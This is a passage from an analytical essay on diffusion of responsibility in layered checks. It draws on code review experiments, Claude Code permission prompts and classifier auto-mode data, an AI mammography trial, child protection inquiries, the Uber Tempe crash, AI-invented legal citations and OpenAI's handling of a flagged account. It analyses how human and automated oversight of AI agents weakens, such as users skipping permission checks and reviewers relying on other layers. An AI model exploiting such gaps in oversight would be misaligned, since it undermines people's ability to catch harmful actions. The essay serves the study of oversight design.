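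The assignment might have worked by making one person responsible, or by bringing the change to someone who knew the code. Two other experiments at Meta make the second explanation less likely. In one, a new recommendation system raised the share of reviews handled by one of its top three suggestions from 59% to 73%, but reviews got no faster. In the other, the system favoured suitable reviewers who had less reviewing to do, and speed again didn't change significantly. Both experiments covered a wider range of changes than those sent only to a team, so they don't rule out the second explanation.

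The result resembles Campos-Mercade's finding that most bystanders were willing to help but waited to see whether someone else would. It doesn't show that engineers read code less carefully when they share the job. Only one person had to accept each change, so the team was a single layer of review for which nobody in particular was responsible. Naming a reviewer made one person responsible while still letting everyone else look. An AI company could likewise assign each alert from its monitors to a named person and let others look at it too.

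### Approving almost everything an agent does

The permission prompts in Claude Code are the closest equivalent to a required double check in everyday AI use. Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that users accept 93% of these prompts, and its August figure was 97%. The two figures may cover different users and periods, so the rise is not good evidence that people are becoming less careful.

Even the level says little about care, since most commands are safe. The testers' approval of planted dangerous commands is better evidence of carelessness.

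Diffusion of responsibility is not the obvious explanation for that carelessness, because the transcript classifier replaces manual prompts and a user in manual mode can't fall back on it. Some users may wrongly believe that they can, or may trust the model's own training to prevent anything serious.

Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many more allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

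Whether this is careless depends on what replaces the prompts. If the agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it can't reach anything valuable, the sandbox provides protection in their place. Letting an agent run freely on a computer with access to a live database removes a layer of protection without replacing it. Anthropic's figures do not distinguish between these cases.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. It had a model grade each one for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Such harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier decides. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The safety system may also have flagged some auto mode sessions for commands that the classifier then blocked,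 which would lower the share of harmful sessions in auto mode.

Letting the classifier handle routine approvals seems sensible for most work. The human check it replaces caught few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and removing that check leaves people more time for decisions they do scrutinise, such as whether to accept a plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

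### Interrupting instead of approving

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer steps in advance but interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic research finding that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. That share passes 40% after roughly 750 sessions. New users interrupt the agent in about 5% of work steps, and experienced users in around 9%.

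Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If they had just stopped paying attention, interruptions should have become rarer. The figures are therefore some of the better evidence that people are changing when they check, and not only checking less.

The increase may have other causes. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, while a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt it, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if both were equally watchful. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, or interrupt because it is slow or has misunderstood them rather than because it is about to do damage. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the beginning than those who gave up.

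Settings may explain part of the shift in approvals. Anthropic notes in its study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time. Some users may have wanted more independence from the start and only later learned how to change the default.

Interrupting an agent also protects against fewer kinds of mistake than approving its actions does. It works when an agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, since the user can stop it halfway and undo the changes. It would not have saved the shared branches in the earlier example, because a delete command finishes before anyone can react. Users who rely on interruptions still need something that checks irreversible commands before they run.

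### AI in place of a second radiologist

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a system in which AI decided how many radiologists were needed. The trial followed the women long enough to detect cancers missed at screening.

The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, so roughly nine in ten women had a single reader.

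The researchers reported their results in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which mainly confirmed that the new system was not finding fewer cancers. The final results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026). They concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due.

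| | Two radiologists | AI triage |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Interval cancers, total | 93 | 82 |
| Women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main test was for non-inferiority, and the new system passed, meaning that its interval cancer rate did not exceed the old one's by more than a margin set in advance. The 12% drop in interval cancers was not statistically significant, as the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out, so AI triage has not been shown to prevent them.

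Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was significantly higher with AI triage. Based on the figures in the table, screening caught about 80% of all the cancers with AI triage and 74% with two radiologists, so it missed about 20% and 26%. Both miss rates are probably overestimates, because some interval cancers start growing only after the screening.

Measured sensitivity may also exaggerate the improvement. AI triage found about 74 more cancers than double reading did, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still help, and according to the position paper, most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But if some would never have caused harm, detecting them raises measured sensitivity without protecting anyone.

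The trial shows that having a second person check every case is not always the best use of that person. Most women in the AI arm had one fewer human reader, yet the arm as a whole was no worse off. Second readings were concentrated on the cases where another opinion was most likely to matter. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence on the habits of Claude Code users, because the researchers assigned women at random and counted the cancers that screening missed.

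The trial does not show whether any radiologist took more or less care. A radiologist reading alone knows that no colleague will catch a missed cancer, which should encourage attention, but also sees that the AI has given the image a low score, which could discourage it. The trial changed the number of readers, the risk scores and the marks on the images at once, so the effects could have cancelled out. It also didn't include women whose mammograms had one reader and no AI, so it can't show how much the second radiologist contributes under the standard system.

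The radiologists could see the AI's marks, so their checks were primed, but the system still worked. A second check therefore does not always have to be independent. Marks can help a reader notice something suspicious that they would otherwise overlook. The danger is that readers will overlook problems in images that the AI leaves unmarked and scores as low risk, just as students in the experiment overlooked defects that a reliable robot had missed.

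Many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI-supported screening. Counting interval cancers among women with low scores over the coming years would show whether single readers still catch what the AI misses once they are used to it being right.

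## Findings of inquiries into multi-agency child protection

In child protection, a teacher, a police officer, a doctor and a social worker each see a different part of a child's life, and any of them can act or refer the case to someone else. This differs from a dose check, in which two nurses look at the same syringe. Layers of AI oversight are closer to child protection because they receive different information and can pass problems on. Each transfer adds the risk that the person handing over a case wrongly believes someone else now has it.

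Public inquiries into deaths record these transfers in unusual detail because they collect each agency's files and ask witnesses what they knew and whom they expected to act.

### Victoria Climbié and the hospital social worker

Victoria Climbié was eight when she died in London in February 2000, after months of abuse by her great-aunt, Marie-Therese Kouao, and Kouao's partner, Carl Manning. A court convicted both of murder. *The Victoria Climbié Inquiry* (Laming, 2003) listed the organisations that had known about her: three housing authorities, four social services departments, two police child protection teams, two hospitals and a specialist centre run by the NSPCC, a children's charity. Haringey council closed her case on the day she died. The inquiry's lawyer counted 12 occasions when one of the organisations could have stepped in successfully.

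In July 1999, North Middlesex Hospital admitted Victoria with scalds to her head and face. The hospital social worker, Ms Johns, worked for Enfield council, but Haringey was responsible for Victoria's case. The doctor who admitted Victoria ticked a box on the child protection form to say she wanted more information before committing herself. Johns told the ward that social services would take no further action until a doctor had clearly diagnosed deliberate injury and someone had told the parents. Johns was therefore waiting for a diagnosis while the doctor waited for more information. Johns later accepted that no rule had stopped her from acting sooner.

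On 27 July the doctor rang Johns with new concerns. Victoria had old scars all over her body, including marks shaped like a belt buckle, and had wet herself when Kouao visited. Johns went to the ward but decided not to speak to Victoria, because she had no parental permission and did not want to spoil evidence for the police. Laming thought this decision was fundamentally wrong. That afternoon, Johns referred the case to Haringey by phone.

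From then on, Johns told the inquiry, "All the action was now their action". When a consultant mentioned that the ward's play therapist had made observations of Victoria, Johns did not follow them up. Enfield's procedures required her manager to agree the transfer formally with a manager in Haringey, but her manager never did.

Johns still cared about the case. Laming praised her clear and thorough notes, and the next day she went to Haringey's planning meeting without first getting permission because she feared for Victoria's safety. People can work hard on a case and still leave the decisive step to somebody else. Experiments that measure effort by how much each person inspects would not detect this.

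The meeting created more confusion. Haringey held it at a council office, although its procedures required it to be at the hospital, and no doctor came. Haringey's file lists 18 action points, but Johns wrote down only 12, and the procedures did not entitle her to a copy of the minutes. She believed five tasks were hers, but the chair's record gave her, as the hospital social worker, three. Lisa Arthurworrey, the social worker who then took over the case, had not attended.

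Some information never reached the meeting. The ward notes showed that another hospital had admitted Victoria earlier that month, and a form showed her contact with another social services department. Haringey did not learn of either in time. Haringey had also told Johns that it did not know the family, although the admitting doctor had phoned its out-of-hours team about Victoria two days before.

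### Arthur Labinjo-Hughes, Star Hobson and Sara Sharif

Twenty years later, reviewers were still describing similar problems. In 2022 the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel, a national body that examines the most serious cases in England, reported on the murders of six-year-old Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and sixteen-month-old Star Hobson. Each was killed in 2020 by a parent's partner, after relatives had reported bruises. The panel found that professionals gave too little weight to the relatives' warnings. It also found that agencies did not share or seek enough information, did not challenge each other's conclusions, and at key moments failed to start the formal process that would have brought them together.

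In November 2025 Surrey's safeguarding partnership published its review of the death of Sara Sharif, a ten-year-old whose father and stepmother murdered her in August 2023. Her school had reported bruises to the council that March, but children's services closed the referral within days. Her father then withdrew her from school to educate her at home. The day before she died, council staff tried to visit the family about her home education but went to their old address.

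Sara's school had passed on its warning, so a stricter duty on schools to share information would not have been enough to protect her. The council misjudged the referral and later used the wrong address. Taking Sara out of school also separated her from the adults who had noticed the bruises.

### Southport and a child who was dangerous to others

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old with a knife attacked a children's dance club in Southport, in north-west England. He murdered three girls and injured eight other children and two adults. The Southport Inquiry (2026), chaired by Sir Adrian Fulford, published its Phase 1 report on 13 April 2026. The report refers to the attacker only as AR.

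This case differs from the others because the child was a danger to other people. Most of the services around AR existed to protect children from harm, so they tended to focus on his safety rather than the risk he posed to others.

The warnings began in October 2019, when AR, aged 13, told the helpline Childline that he wanted to kill another pupil. He told police officers who visited that night that he had taken a knife to school about ten times and would have used it if things had gone far enough. The police referred him to Lancashire council's safeguarding hub, which receives such reports, and the hub passed the case to an early-help service that works with families by consent. His school excluded him.

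Staff at AR's next school, The Acorns School, told the police in early December that he might "fall through the cracks" because he lived in Lancashire but had a doctor in neighbouring Sefton. A week later, he returned to his old school with a modified hockey stick and a kitchen knife, looking for the boy he had threatened. Staff chased him, and he hit another pupil with the stick.

Social services then chaired two meetings with the police, schools and health services, where the agencies concluded that neither AR nor his brother was at risk of serious harm. That may well have been correct, but it did not address whether AR was a danger to others, which was the question the attack had raised. The full assessment in February 2020 again focused on risks to AR.

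### Who was leading

The table shows what several agencies decided and whom they expected to help AR or deal with the danger.

| Date | Agency and decision | Expected to act |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | A Lancashire police team considered that a referral to Prevent, the government's counter-radicalisation programme, settled who would lead | Prevent |
| 31 January 2020 | Prevent closed its first referral, having found no terrorism concern | Other agencies already involved |
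| 11 February 2020 | The forensic mental health service recommended psychological help for AR's high-risk behaviour | The general children's mental health service |
| 4 March 2020 | Social services downgraded the case | The early-help service |
| May 2021 | Prevent closed its third referral | A specialist school, once AR had a place |

The forensic service left the choice of treatment to the general mental health service, which three days later reported no mental health concerns and planned no further support. The forensic service closed the case in March without a structured assessment of the danger AR posed to others. The early-help service closed the case in June and planned to reopen it in September, although The Acorns School had explained why AR needed support over the summer.

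At a meeting in January 2020, the agencies discussed who should assess the risk. Someone suggested that the school had been left "holding the baby!", but no agency took the lead. Witnesses later gave the inquiry inconsistent answers about who had been responsible for the risk. Only the youth justice service accepted part of the role, saying it had been responsible for assessing AR's risk during his court order, from February 2020 to January 2021.

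Sir Adrian Fulford, chair of the Southport Inquiry, described a "merry-go-round" of referrals, assessments, closures and hand-offs. The inquiry's most important conclusion, by its own account, is that agencies must stop passing a risk to others while closing or downgrading their own involvement. Fulford accepted that everyone had acted in good faith and judged a few of the staff outstandingly good.

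The witnesses' answers are weak evidence of what they believed at the time, because after a mass murder they have legal and personal reasons to deny that their agency was in charge. The records from 2020 are better evidence, because the people who wrote them did not know what AR would do. They show agencies stepping back while expecting help to come from elsewhere, which is close to the definition of diffusion of responsibility.

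Official language may have encouraged this. In a joint statement to the inquiry, LCSAP (2025), the safeguarding partnership of Lancashire's council, police and NHS board, described its functions as the "equal responsibility of each partner agency". The phrase describes the partnership's legal position, not the daily handling of AR's case, but three bodies with equal responsibility can each reasonably expect another to act first.

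But some agencies may have withdrawn because the job was not theirs. Prevent dealt with terrorism, child protection with harm to the child, and early help largely with parenting and family relationships. Fulford concluded that none of the three covered the danger AR posed. The case therefore resembles the bystander experiments, in which nobody had the job of helping, more than the double-checking experiments. Telling staff to take their existing duties more seriously would still have left that danger uncovered.

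The Acorns School behaved differently from the other agencies. It made all three referrals to Prevent, asked for a joint risk assessment and kept objecting when others closed the case. It saw AR more than they did, and its staff and pupils were in danger. Varian's model, in which the party with the most to lose does most of the work, would predict this. But the school had little power to do more than refer him again.

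### Three failures that look alike

Inquiries often list "poor information sharing" and "failure to take responsibility" together, but it helps to distinguish them from each other and from ordinary bad judgement.

| Failure | Climbié | Southport | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information not passed on | Haringey did not learn of the earlier hospital stay before its meeting | Prevent did not receive the school's record of AR's internet searches | Shared records |
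| Information passed on, with the duty assumed to go with it | Johns left the next steps to Haringey | Police considered their role complete once they had told the safeguarding hub | The referrer stays responsible until someone accepts the case |
| Poor judgement by one agency | Johns decided not to speak to Victoria | Prevent closed a referral that described knife-carrying with intent to stab | Training, supervision or a second opinion |

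Only the failure in the middle row is diffusion of responsibility. In Southport, the hub also made that failure hard to correct, because the police did not routinely hear what the hub had done with their referrals. When the hub did nothing, the police had no prompt to step in again.

All three failures appear in the events of 17 March 2022. AR went missing, and police found him on a bus with a kitchen knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone and mentioned making poison. Two probationary constables, who knew little of his history, took him home. The police put his behaviour down to mental illness and soon closed the knife investigation.

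One of the constables sent the safeguarding hub a high-risk referral. Hub staff tried to contact AR's mother, got no response and closed the case. A mental health worker spoke to AR the day after the incident. He did not mention the knife, and she recorded no change in his risk. The Acorns School sent his file to his new school, where nobody opened it until after the murders.

Fulford believed that officers who adequately understood AR's past would have arrested him. They would then probably have searched his home and found the seeds he had bought to make ricin, a lethal poison. This explanation attributes the failure mainly to missing information, but judgement must also have played a part, because the officers already knew that AR had a knife and had said he wanted to stab someone. The new school had the information but did not read it, so a law requiring agencies to send more files would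 not have prevented its failure.

AI companies could use the same distinctions when an alert leads to no action. If a monitor's log never reached the reviewer, the company should repair the connection. If the reviewer received the log but assumed the security team was handling it, the company should change how people accept responsibility for alerts. If the reviewer read the log and wrongly judged it harmless, neither change would help much.

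### What a single disaster cannot show

When several agencies could each have prevented a death, the death occurs only if all of them fail. An inquiry will therefore always find a string of missed chances, even in a system that works well. Suppose 100,000 children are in serious danger, and each has 12 independent 50% chances of being rescued. About 24 children would die. An inquiry into any of those deaths would find 12 failures and could easily conclude that having so many agencies was the problem, although the system had rescued the other 99,976.

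Real failures are rarely independent, which makes diffusion of responsibility harder to identify. Laming found that the agencies were underfunded, short of staff and badly led. In 1998/99 Brent council spent £14.5 million on services for children and families, although the government's formula allowed for £28 million. Departments short of money may close cases quickly whether or not they expect anyone else to step in. That would be correlated failure, even if it looked like diffusion of responsibility in the files. Shortage can also cause diffusion, since an overworked team has a motive to believe that a case belongs to someone else.

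Inquiries examine failures, and nobody publishes a comparable account of cases in which a second agency caught what the first had missed. When a teacher questions a social worker's decision and gets it reversed, the result is a note in a file rather than a public report. Without a count of these successes, inquiries can't show whether several agencies together catch more than a single careful agency would.

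Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. AR's remark in class that the Manchester Arena bombing had been "a good battle" looks ominous now, but he told his teacher that he was giving the attacker's point of view. To judge how alarming his record was, one would need to know how many other boys with similar records never seriously hurt anyone. Fulford answers that the planned attack of December 2019 put AR's intentions beyond doubt. This is convincing for everything after that date, but less so for the earlier signs. Laming also acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, but argued that saving Victoria had required only basic good practice, such as a manager looking in a file.

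Inquiries are also poor at showing how much each cause contributed. Fulford concluded that the attack would not have happened if AR's parents had reported what they knew in the week before it. He also thought it highly likely that proper arrangements from December 2019 would have prevented it. Both can be true, because either change could have been enough on its own. But findings like these do not show how much diffusion of responsibility contributed, or which reform would prevent the most deaths in future.

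Successive inquiries have also reached similar findings. The University of Edinburgh's *Victoria Climbié dies* notes that Laming's main findings on assessment, communication, skills and resources had appeared in earlier inquiries. *Making the Most of the Victoria Climbie Inquiry Report* (Reder and Duncan, 2004) argued that nobody had adequately carried out the significant improvements those inquiries called for. Alternatively, governments may have carried out some of the recommendations and found that they didn't work. It may also be that any close study of a disaster will find poor communication, because staff forget to pass things on in successful cases too.

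### When procedure replaces judgement

Inquiries usually lead to more rules. Eileen Munro, a professor of social policy, criticized this pattern in a 2011 government-commissioned review of child protection in England. She concluded that each new procedure had seemed reasonable by itself, but together they had led social workers to focus too much on following rules and too little on understanding and helping children. She recommended cutting back national rules, including fixed timescales for assessments, and giving professionals more room to use their expertise.

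The Climbié case includes a small example of Munro's concern. Johns repeatedly asked the doctors to complete the child protection forms properly, but never spoke to the child the forms were about. Even Laming thought her attention to the forms was understandable, since the doctors had not given a clear written opinion. But the preconditions she applied were not in the written procedures, and cutting those procedures would not have helped if staff were making up their own.

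Munro's warning leaves open how much procedure is right. Haringey's requirement to meet at the hospital might have brought a doctor to the meeting if the council had followed it. A better test of a rule is whether it makes someone examine the danger. Ticking a box to confirm that a school has received a file does not do this. A requirement to read the file and write a safety plan comes closer.

### One lead body

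Fulford recommended that the inquiry's second phase consider a single body to record, monitor and coordinate work with children who pose a high risk of serious harm. The body could be an existing agency, a new one, or a joint structure like the one that supervises dangerous offenders after prison. One named person within it would probably have to make sure the other agencies worked together. Fulford also wanted a shared tool for assessing risk, so that a social worker's "medium risk" would mean the same thing to a police officer.

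No such body exists yet. The government agreed with all 67 recommendations but left ten, including this one, for the second phase to consider (Home Office, *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry*, 2026). That phase began on 8 July 2026 (Temple Garden Chambers, *Southport Inquiry Phase 2 Begins*, 2026), and its report is due in spring 2027. Two weeks of seminar-style hearings were due to start in September (Barlow, *Families hope second phase of Southport inquiry will bring change*, 2026). A Home Office taskforce is examining how agencies decide who is responsible for a risk, particularly when a case moves between them.

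In October 2026 an adviser to the Local Government Association told the Southport inquiry that councils need clearer guidance on people prone to extreme violence, so that they don't have to decide whether someone is a potential terrorist (Merrick, 2026, *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance*).

Laming had considered a national child protection agency in 2003 and rejected it, arguing that protecting children is hard to separate from supporting their families and that the new agency would probably have to recruit the existing agencies' staff. Laming instead wanted a clear line of accountability within each organisation, from the most senior manager down. Fulford's proposal conflicts with this less than it appears to, because Laming rejected an agency that would do all the work, whereas Fulford's proposal could leave most of the work with the existing agencies and make one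 body answerable for whether it gets done.

A lead agency could make matters worse if other agencies misunderstand its role. In December 2019 the Lancashire police team believed that Prevent had taken the case as lead agency, but Prevent was considering only whether AR might be drawn into terrorism. A lead agency therefore has to explicitly accept responsibility for the whole danger, and the other agencies need to know what remains their job. The lead agency also needs enough power to act on what it finds, as the designated safety lead had in the teams of AI agents.

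### Joint child protection teams

England has moved faster on a different remedy, multi-agency child protection teams. The 2022 review recommended a dedicated multi-agency unit in every area, and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 requires councils, police and NHS boards to set up the teams. Each will include social workers, a police representative, a health professional and someone with experience of education. The government is introducing them as part of a £2.4 billion reform programme, which also gives each family receiving help one lead practitioner.

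Staff who sit together can ask each other what a note meant, and a doctor on the team would have been useful at Haringey's meeting. But Laming warned that a dedicated team might blur its members' separate responsibilities. The bystander and rail control studies give some support to that concern, since people who worked within sight or hearing of each other lost some of the benefit of having more people. Teams could reduce this loss by having each member write down a view of the case before the group discusses it.

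The teams might have made little difference in AR's case. They will deal with significant harm inside the home, outside it and online, but their framework has focused on harm to the child. The Department for Education has consulted on how to include the danger a child poses to others, and expects to update its guidance by spring 2027.

It is too early to know whether agencies miss fewer dangers with the teams in place. Deaths like Victoria's are so rare that one council could go years without one under either system. Researchers could compare councils that adopted the teams early with those that adopted them late by counting the children who were seriously injured after an agency had closed their case. Counting the abuse each council detects would be misleading, because a more attentive team would find more and appear to be doing worse.

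Other changes concern the point at which one agency hands a case to another. A new legal duty to share information relevant to a child's welfare was due to begin in September 2026. Senior police officers must now approve the closure of any repeat referral to Prevent. The Home Office and counter-terrorism police are working out how to tell other agencies when a case falls below Prevent's threshold but still needs attention. If that works, a school or police force will at least know when a case has come back to it.

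An AI company could easily copy this by having its alert system keep each alert assigned to the person who raised it until a named colleague accepts it, and return the alert if that colleague closes it without acting. Someone would still have to judge the alert correctly, but nobody could stop being responsible for it just by sending it on.

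## Incident reports, court findings and interviews about AI systems

Investigators and courts have examined several AI failures in which more than one safeguard should have worked. Like child protection inquiries, these investigations start from a harm, so a list of failed layers is weak evidence that responsibility was diffused. Stronger evidence would show that people in one layer did less because another layer existed. A person might have given the other layer as a reason for doing less, or the same person might have checked some material carefully but skipped the part that a colleague seemed to have covered.

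### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

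The driving system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It labelled her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not calculate that her path would cross the car's. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, suppressed braking for one second, then sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

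Four other protections were missing or weaker than they could have been.

| Layer | What Uber did | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's emergency braking | Switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving | The two radars could interfere, and the brakes could not rank competing commands |
| Uber's emergency braking | Delayed it for a second and limited its force | False alarms, and an operator who could take over |
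| A second employee in the car | Removed in autumn 2017 | A new tablet made note-taking easy enough for one person, and Uber could run more cars |
| Review of video from inside the car | Did it rarely | None given |

Volvo's automatic braking would probably have saved the woman's life. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, but when a British testing organisation repeated the scenario with a real car and a dummy, the car also either stopped in time or slowed a lot. Even so, switching off the braking does not pass the test for diffusion of responsibility, because Volvo and Uber both gave technical reasons for it and neither company mentioned the operator. Uber solved both technical problems within nine months of the crash by changing its radar frequency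 and agreeing with Volvo which system's commands should take priority. It might have done so earlier without a person to fall back on, but that is a guess.

Uber's engineers designed its automated braking to do less because a human operator was there to step in. The system waited before braking so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take control. If the braking the engineers allowed could no longer prevent a crash, the system did not brake hard to make it less severe. According to the NTSB, the design relied on the operator instead.

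This was not necessarily careless, because a car that brakes hard for imaginary obstacles is also dangerous, and other vehicles had already run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times. Anthropic made a similar trade-off with its two-stage classifiers, but tested the two stages together. Uber assumed that the operator would be attentive and did not regularly check. The alarm also sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, but only if they spotted the woman without help from the system.

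Diffusion of responsibility explains the operator's behaviour less well. She was the only person in the car, and Uber had trained her to watch the road with her hands near the wheel, but she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone. The NTSB blamed automation complacency. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. She may have expected the system to brake for anything serious, but a record of where she looked can't show that.

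A second employee might have helped, because a colleague in the next seat would have noticed the phone. This would not have doubled the number of people watching the road, since the second employee's main job had been to follow the car's path on a laptop and record unusual events. Uber encouraged operators to report each other's violations, so removing the second employee also weakened this layer of oversight, as reporting became much harder once each operator drove alone.

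Supervisors could have caught the phone use on video. Uber said managers occasionally spot-checked the videos, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy this way, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Supervisors may have relied on the training or on reports from colleagues, which would be diffusion of responsibility, or they may have been busy with other work. Uber had no safety department and no manager whose only job was safety, so neglect is at least as likely as diffusion.

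After the crash, Uber put two people back in each car, turned Volvo's braking back on, removed the one-second delay and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away. It also cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. Because Uber made these changes at once, its later safety record can't show which layer mattered most.

### Invented citations in Lacey v. State Farm

In April 2025, lawyers suing the insurer State Farm submitted a ten-page brief in which about nine of the 27 legal citations were wrong. At least two of the cited cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle a dispute over evidence, discovered this when he tried to read them. His sanctions order, filed in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), includes sworn statements from three of the lawyers.

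The lawyers came from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates. A senior partner at Ellis George, who was busy preparing for another trial, used three AI tools to research an outline. He emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning AI. An associate there drafted the brief, a K&L Gates partner commented on it, and Ellis George finalised and filed it. Nobody looked up the citations from the outline. The table, based on the statements and a later submission by the firms, shows where each lawyer said the check should have happened.

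| Lawyer | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Ellis George partner, who wrote the outline | The people drafting the brief would check the citations |
| K&L Gates associate, who drafted the brief | Ellis George had already checked them |
| K&L Gates partner, who commented on the draft | Ellis George would check them before filing |

This is close to a textbook case of diffusion of responsibility. The most informative evidence is the associate's statement that he had verified the cases he found himself but not the ones from the outline. He knew how to check a citation and was working on one brief to one deadline, so the difference was whether someone else seemed to have done the checking. He had also worked at Ellis George and respected its standards, so he resembles the second checkers in the laboratory who were less careful after a reliable colleague. But those volunteers could see the first checker's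 verdicts, whereas the associate had only a list of citations and inferred that someone had verified them.

The lawyers wrote these statements while facing sanctions, and assuming someone else had checked sounds better than not bothering to check. Wilner saw no reason to doubt the statements, and all three lawyers admitted fault. But the three accounts are not independent, because the Ellis George partner said he had compared his findings with his colleagues', and the statements list the same errors in much the same words. The associate's search history on Westlaw, the legal database he used, could show whether he looked up one set of cases and not the other.

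Haste may also explain why the lawyers skipped a check. The partner was short of time, several versions of the brief were circulating, and the final one was due at noon. But reliance on colleagues better explains which check the associate skipped.

Wilner then emailed the lawyers about two citations he could not verify. They removed those two and resubmitted the brief the same day with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. The K&L Gates partner later said he had been confident the problem was mostly limited to what the court had identified. The lawyers had treated Wilner's two examples as a complete list, much as a primed checker looks only where the first checker has pointed.

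After Wilner ordered the three lawyers to explain themselves, each checked the whole brief and listed ten citations that needed correcting, including some with minor errors. By then they knew something was wrong and had to sign under penalty of perjury, but their success still shows that the errors were not hard to find. One lawyer who looked up every case would have caught the invented ones, so correlated failure is a poor explanation.

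US federal court rules already made someone answerable for the brief, because a lawyer who presents a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law. Ellis George still did not check the brief, and the rule gave K&L Gates a defence, as the firm pointed out that it had neither signed nor filed the document. K&L Gates also blocked its own lawyers from using AI tools without training, but that restriction did not cover an AI-written outline that arrived by email.

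Wilner called the affair "a collective debacle". He threw out the brief and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100 between them, with each liable for the whole amount, but he did not penalise any individual lawyer.

A lawyer working alone who trusted the AI tools would have filed the same invented cases, so this case does not show that a team of lawyers is worse than a lone one. Wilner noted that courts now regularly deal with misuse of AI by lawyers and by people representing themselves, and the latter have no colleague to rely on.

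### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, according to police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described how the company handled a user's account in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because the company saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

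Several OpenAI employees urged senior leaders to alert the police, according to The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Families and officials have since gone to court. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports allegations that the company's global affairs team blocked recommendations to call the police, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia, in its own lawsuit, blames the chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province bases this on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm the newspaper's story.

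Neither version meets the test for diffusion. If O'Leary is right, the reviewers examined the account and it did not meet the rule they applied. If the plaintiffs are right, staff pressed for action and someone with more authority refused. That would be the reverse of diffusion, because one party made the final decision.

The case looks more like a judgement about where to set the threshold for referring accounts to the police. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers see 10,000 accounts with violent content, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule might refer 100 accounts, including those of four attackers. A looser one might refer 1,000, including those of eight. The looser rule reports four more attackers, but also 896 more harmless people. Under any such rule, a company will miss some attackers even if every reviewer reads every word.

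OpenAI's later changes fit this explanation. O'Leary wrote that the company had relaxed its criteria because a user planning violence may not mention a target, a method and a time. She wrote that it would refer the same account today. If so, a different rule would have led to a referral without anyone working harder. But this is the company's own claim, made after the shooting, when the right decision was obvious.

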